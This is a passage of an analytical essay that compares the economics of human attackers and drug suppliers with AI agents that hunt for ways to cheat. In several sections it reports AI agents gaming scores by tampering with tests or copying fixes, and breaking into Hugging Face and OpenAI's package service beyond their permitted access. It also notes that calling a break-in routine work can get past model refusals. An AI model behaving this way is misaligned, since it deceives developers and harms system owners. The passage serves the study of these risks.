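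By 2025, browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The total was still 90, well within the range of the previous four years, and attacks on operating systems and business software had increased. Exploits that escaped a browser's sandbox that year went through the operating system or the hardware instead of the sandbox's own code. A steady total doesn't prove that the same attackers switched targets, and Charrier and colleagues think some browser attacks now go unnoticed because attackers hide them better. But the broad fix in Chrome seems to have held, and attackers with enough money and patience had other software to attack.

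### Opioid suppliers and the next unlisted drug

The drug trade has behaved much like the AI in the happiness story, which plans a new drug as soon as the programmers penalize every drug on the official schedule. In the late 2010s, governments began banning fentanyl-type drugs as a class, and suppliers turned to nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) received a report of one nitazene in 2019, and UNODC (2024) counted 13 for 2023. By February 2026, the total since 2019 had reached 34, and nitazenes had been detected in at least 37 countries (UNODC, 2026).

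Britain banned nitazenes as a class in January 2025, and UNODC (2025) compares the ban to new Chinese controls from July of that year. International control is slower because a UN commission decides on drugs individually. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) announced two more. In May 2026, UNODC (2026) issued a notice about an opioid from a third family that is more potent than fentanyl. Another member of that family had come under international control in 2022, so suppliers had already tried the family before Britain banned nitazenes.

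Pressures other than bans also affected the market. In Estonia and Latvia, nitazenes seem to have "filled a vacuum" after fentanyl and heroin declined, according to a European Union drugs agency study described in Drink and Drugs News' *Almost 90 new synthetic opioids on European market since 2009*.

Switching is probably more persistent here than in burglary because the customers are still there after a ban. When a supplier gives up, the income goes to those who stay, so the trade's search can go on even if most suppliers stop. Criminologists would call some of this offender replacement, since new people take over from those who leave. Similarly, a search by thousands of AI agents can continue after most of them stop.

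### Why most possible attacks never happen

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, began from a puzzle. About two billion people used the internet, many of them carelessly, and most came to no obvious harm in a given year. The traditional rule in computer security is to defend against every possible attack, because the attacker needs only one. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that this rule suits a few high-security settings but is wrong for ordinary crime, because a criminal who wants money has to make a profit on average. An attack is worth repeating only if

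chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of a bank customer whose password is their dog's name. An attacker who learned the name could empty the account. Suppose it costs $1 of work to learn a dog's name, and one name in 1,000 opens an account worth $500. The attacker gains an average of 50 cents per person before costs, and so loses $500,000 after trying a million people. Nobody can make a living from this weakness, even though it is real.

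If one name in 100 opened an account, the attacker would make $4 per person. A tenfold fall in the number of suitable victims removes all the profit, because the cost of looking for them stays the same. An attacker can also put more work into each victim, but according to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, this is profitable only when a few people are worth far more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are.

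The theory could explain why attackers leave so many known weaknesses unused. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020), in *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, tracked more than 10,000 internet-connected industrial devices. Security researchers had described such devices as a grave risk for nearly a decade, but the attacks they predicted still hadn't come, and Dodson and colleagues offer an economic explanation. Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report 2025* estimates that attackers exploited only one in 188 of the software flaws published in 2025.

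Herley's account applies best to attackers who want money. Governments will pay for an attack that could never earn back its cost. In 2023, government spies and the companies that sell them spyware accounted for 48 of the 58 zero-days for which Stone and colleagues could identify a motive. These attackers are also the most likely to try again after a patch.

### What a failed attempt costs a model

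Herley's condition works because a human attacker pays for his own unprofitable attacks and stops when the money runs out. A language model's developer pays for the computing and decides beforehand how much each run may use. An agent that spends 30 turns looking for a way to cheat is therefore using a budget that the developer provided for honest work.

A limit on turns discourages an agent from searching for cheats most when the task is hard but possible, and not at all when the task has no honest solution. Suppose an agent has 50 turns. If an honest repair takes 20, the agent has 30 left to search for a cheat, though little reason to cheat. If an honest repair takes 45, the agent can search for only five turns before it risks failing the task. If no honest repair is possible, the agent can search for all 50 turns, and cheating is the only way to score.

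Penalties in training are closer to the deterrents that criminals face. They should make unrewarding cheats rarer, much as criminals abandon unprofitable attacks. But a failed attempt that brings no penalty does little to discourage another. Qwen's coding agents kept searching project histories even after this had stopped helping them, whereas a thief who kept finding nothing would change his habits sooner.

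Failure can also set a hacker back more than an AI agent, because once defenders catch a zero-day in use, the vendor can patch it, and the attacker may have to start again with a new flaw and a new exploit. Google calls such a discovery a "gift" to defenders. An agent's failed attempts are even more helpful, because the developer can usually read a full record of what the agent tried, while police rarely have such a record of a burglar's attempts. The record is useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI had warnings in May and June 2026, but they did not prevent the July break-in.

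### Attacker and model compared

| | Human attacker | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Few by hand, many if software can repeat the attack | As many as the developer pays for, often in parallel |
| Cost of an attempt | Time, money, the risk of arrest or the loss of an exploit | Little or nothing to the model, unless training penalizes it |
| Aim | Money, information or harm | A finished task or a high score |
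| Knowledge of the defence | Usually partial, and from the outside | Sometimes the whole scoring program, sometimes a wrong guess |
| Response to a block | Many stop, and committed attackers switch | Often honest work where it can succeed, otherwise another cheat or a safe exit if there is one |

A model can make more attempts than human attackers can, and at lower cost, which is the main reason to think its search could be worse. But the difference in aim mostly makes human attackers more dangerous, because they can choose the victim with the most to lose. In the summer of 2025, criminals exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software before a patch existed, and executives at many organizations later received emails from people claiming to have stolen the organizations' data. The thieves wanted that data because its owners would pay to protect it.

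A model pursuing a score causes harm as a by-product. Usually it tampers with a test or copies a bug fix, which misleads the developer and hurts nobody else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get its data for a test, whereas someone trying to injure the company could have sold or destroyed the data. By-product harm can still be serious, as it was for Hugging Face, but the search doesn't favour the most harmful outcome available.

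Harm from an AI system is harder to predict than harm from a thief, because defenders can guess what a thief wants. Herley relies on this when he says that most people can safely use their dog's name as a password. Defenders can't assume that a model will ignore a target because it is worth nothing to a criminal. OpenAI's internal package service held no money and no secrets worth selling, but agents spent weeks getting through it because it stood between them and the internet.

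How much a defender gains from a bluff also differs between human offenders and the July agents. One explanation for the diffusion of benefits is that offenders overestimate a new measure's reach and stay away from places it doesn't cover. The July agents' belief in a check that did not exist had the opposite effect. Burglars who are unsure about the police can stay at home, but these agents had no safe way to opt out.

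When models could do the task honestly, they responded to a block much as offenders do. After NVIDIA closed the network in its tests, models sometimes cheated in other ways but much more often made honest repairs. In the crime studies, displacement was usually smaller than the reduction in crime. The two measures aren't equivalent, and a sealed sandbox offers fewer alternatives than a city, but neither result supports the idea that blocking a route achieves nothing.

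### Attackers who use AI

This contrast is weaker when a human attacker uses an AI system, because the attacker supplies the aim and the system reduces the effort each attempt takes. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first attacker the company had identified using a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. The AI's known role was in developing the exploit, which is less than running an attack from start to finish.

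Cheap labour changes Herley's arithmetic even if nobody discovers a new flaw. If an agent could find out the name of somebody's dog for 1 cent instead of $1, the attacker who lost $500,000 on a million people would make $490,000. Attacks that need individual attention for each victim could then target ordinary people as well as the rich and conspicuous. Banks could respond by refusing dogs' names as passwords, and Charrier and colleagues expect AI to help defenders find and patch flaws as well as to speed up attacks. But defenders would have to reconsider any weakness they had ignored because it was too much trouble to exploit.

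Attackers also have to get the model to cooperate. The refusals in the study of regulatory loopholes suggest that an attacker who describes a break-in as routine work may meet much less resistance than one who states its purpose.
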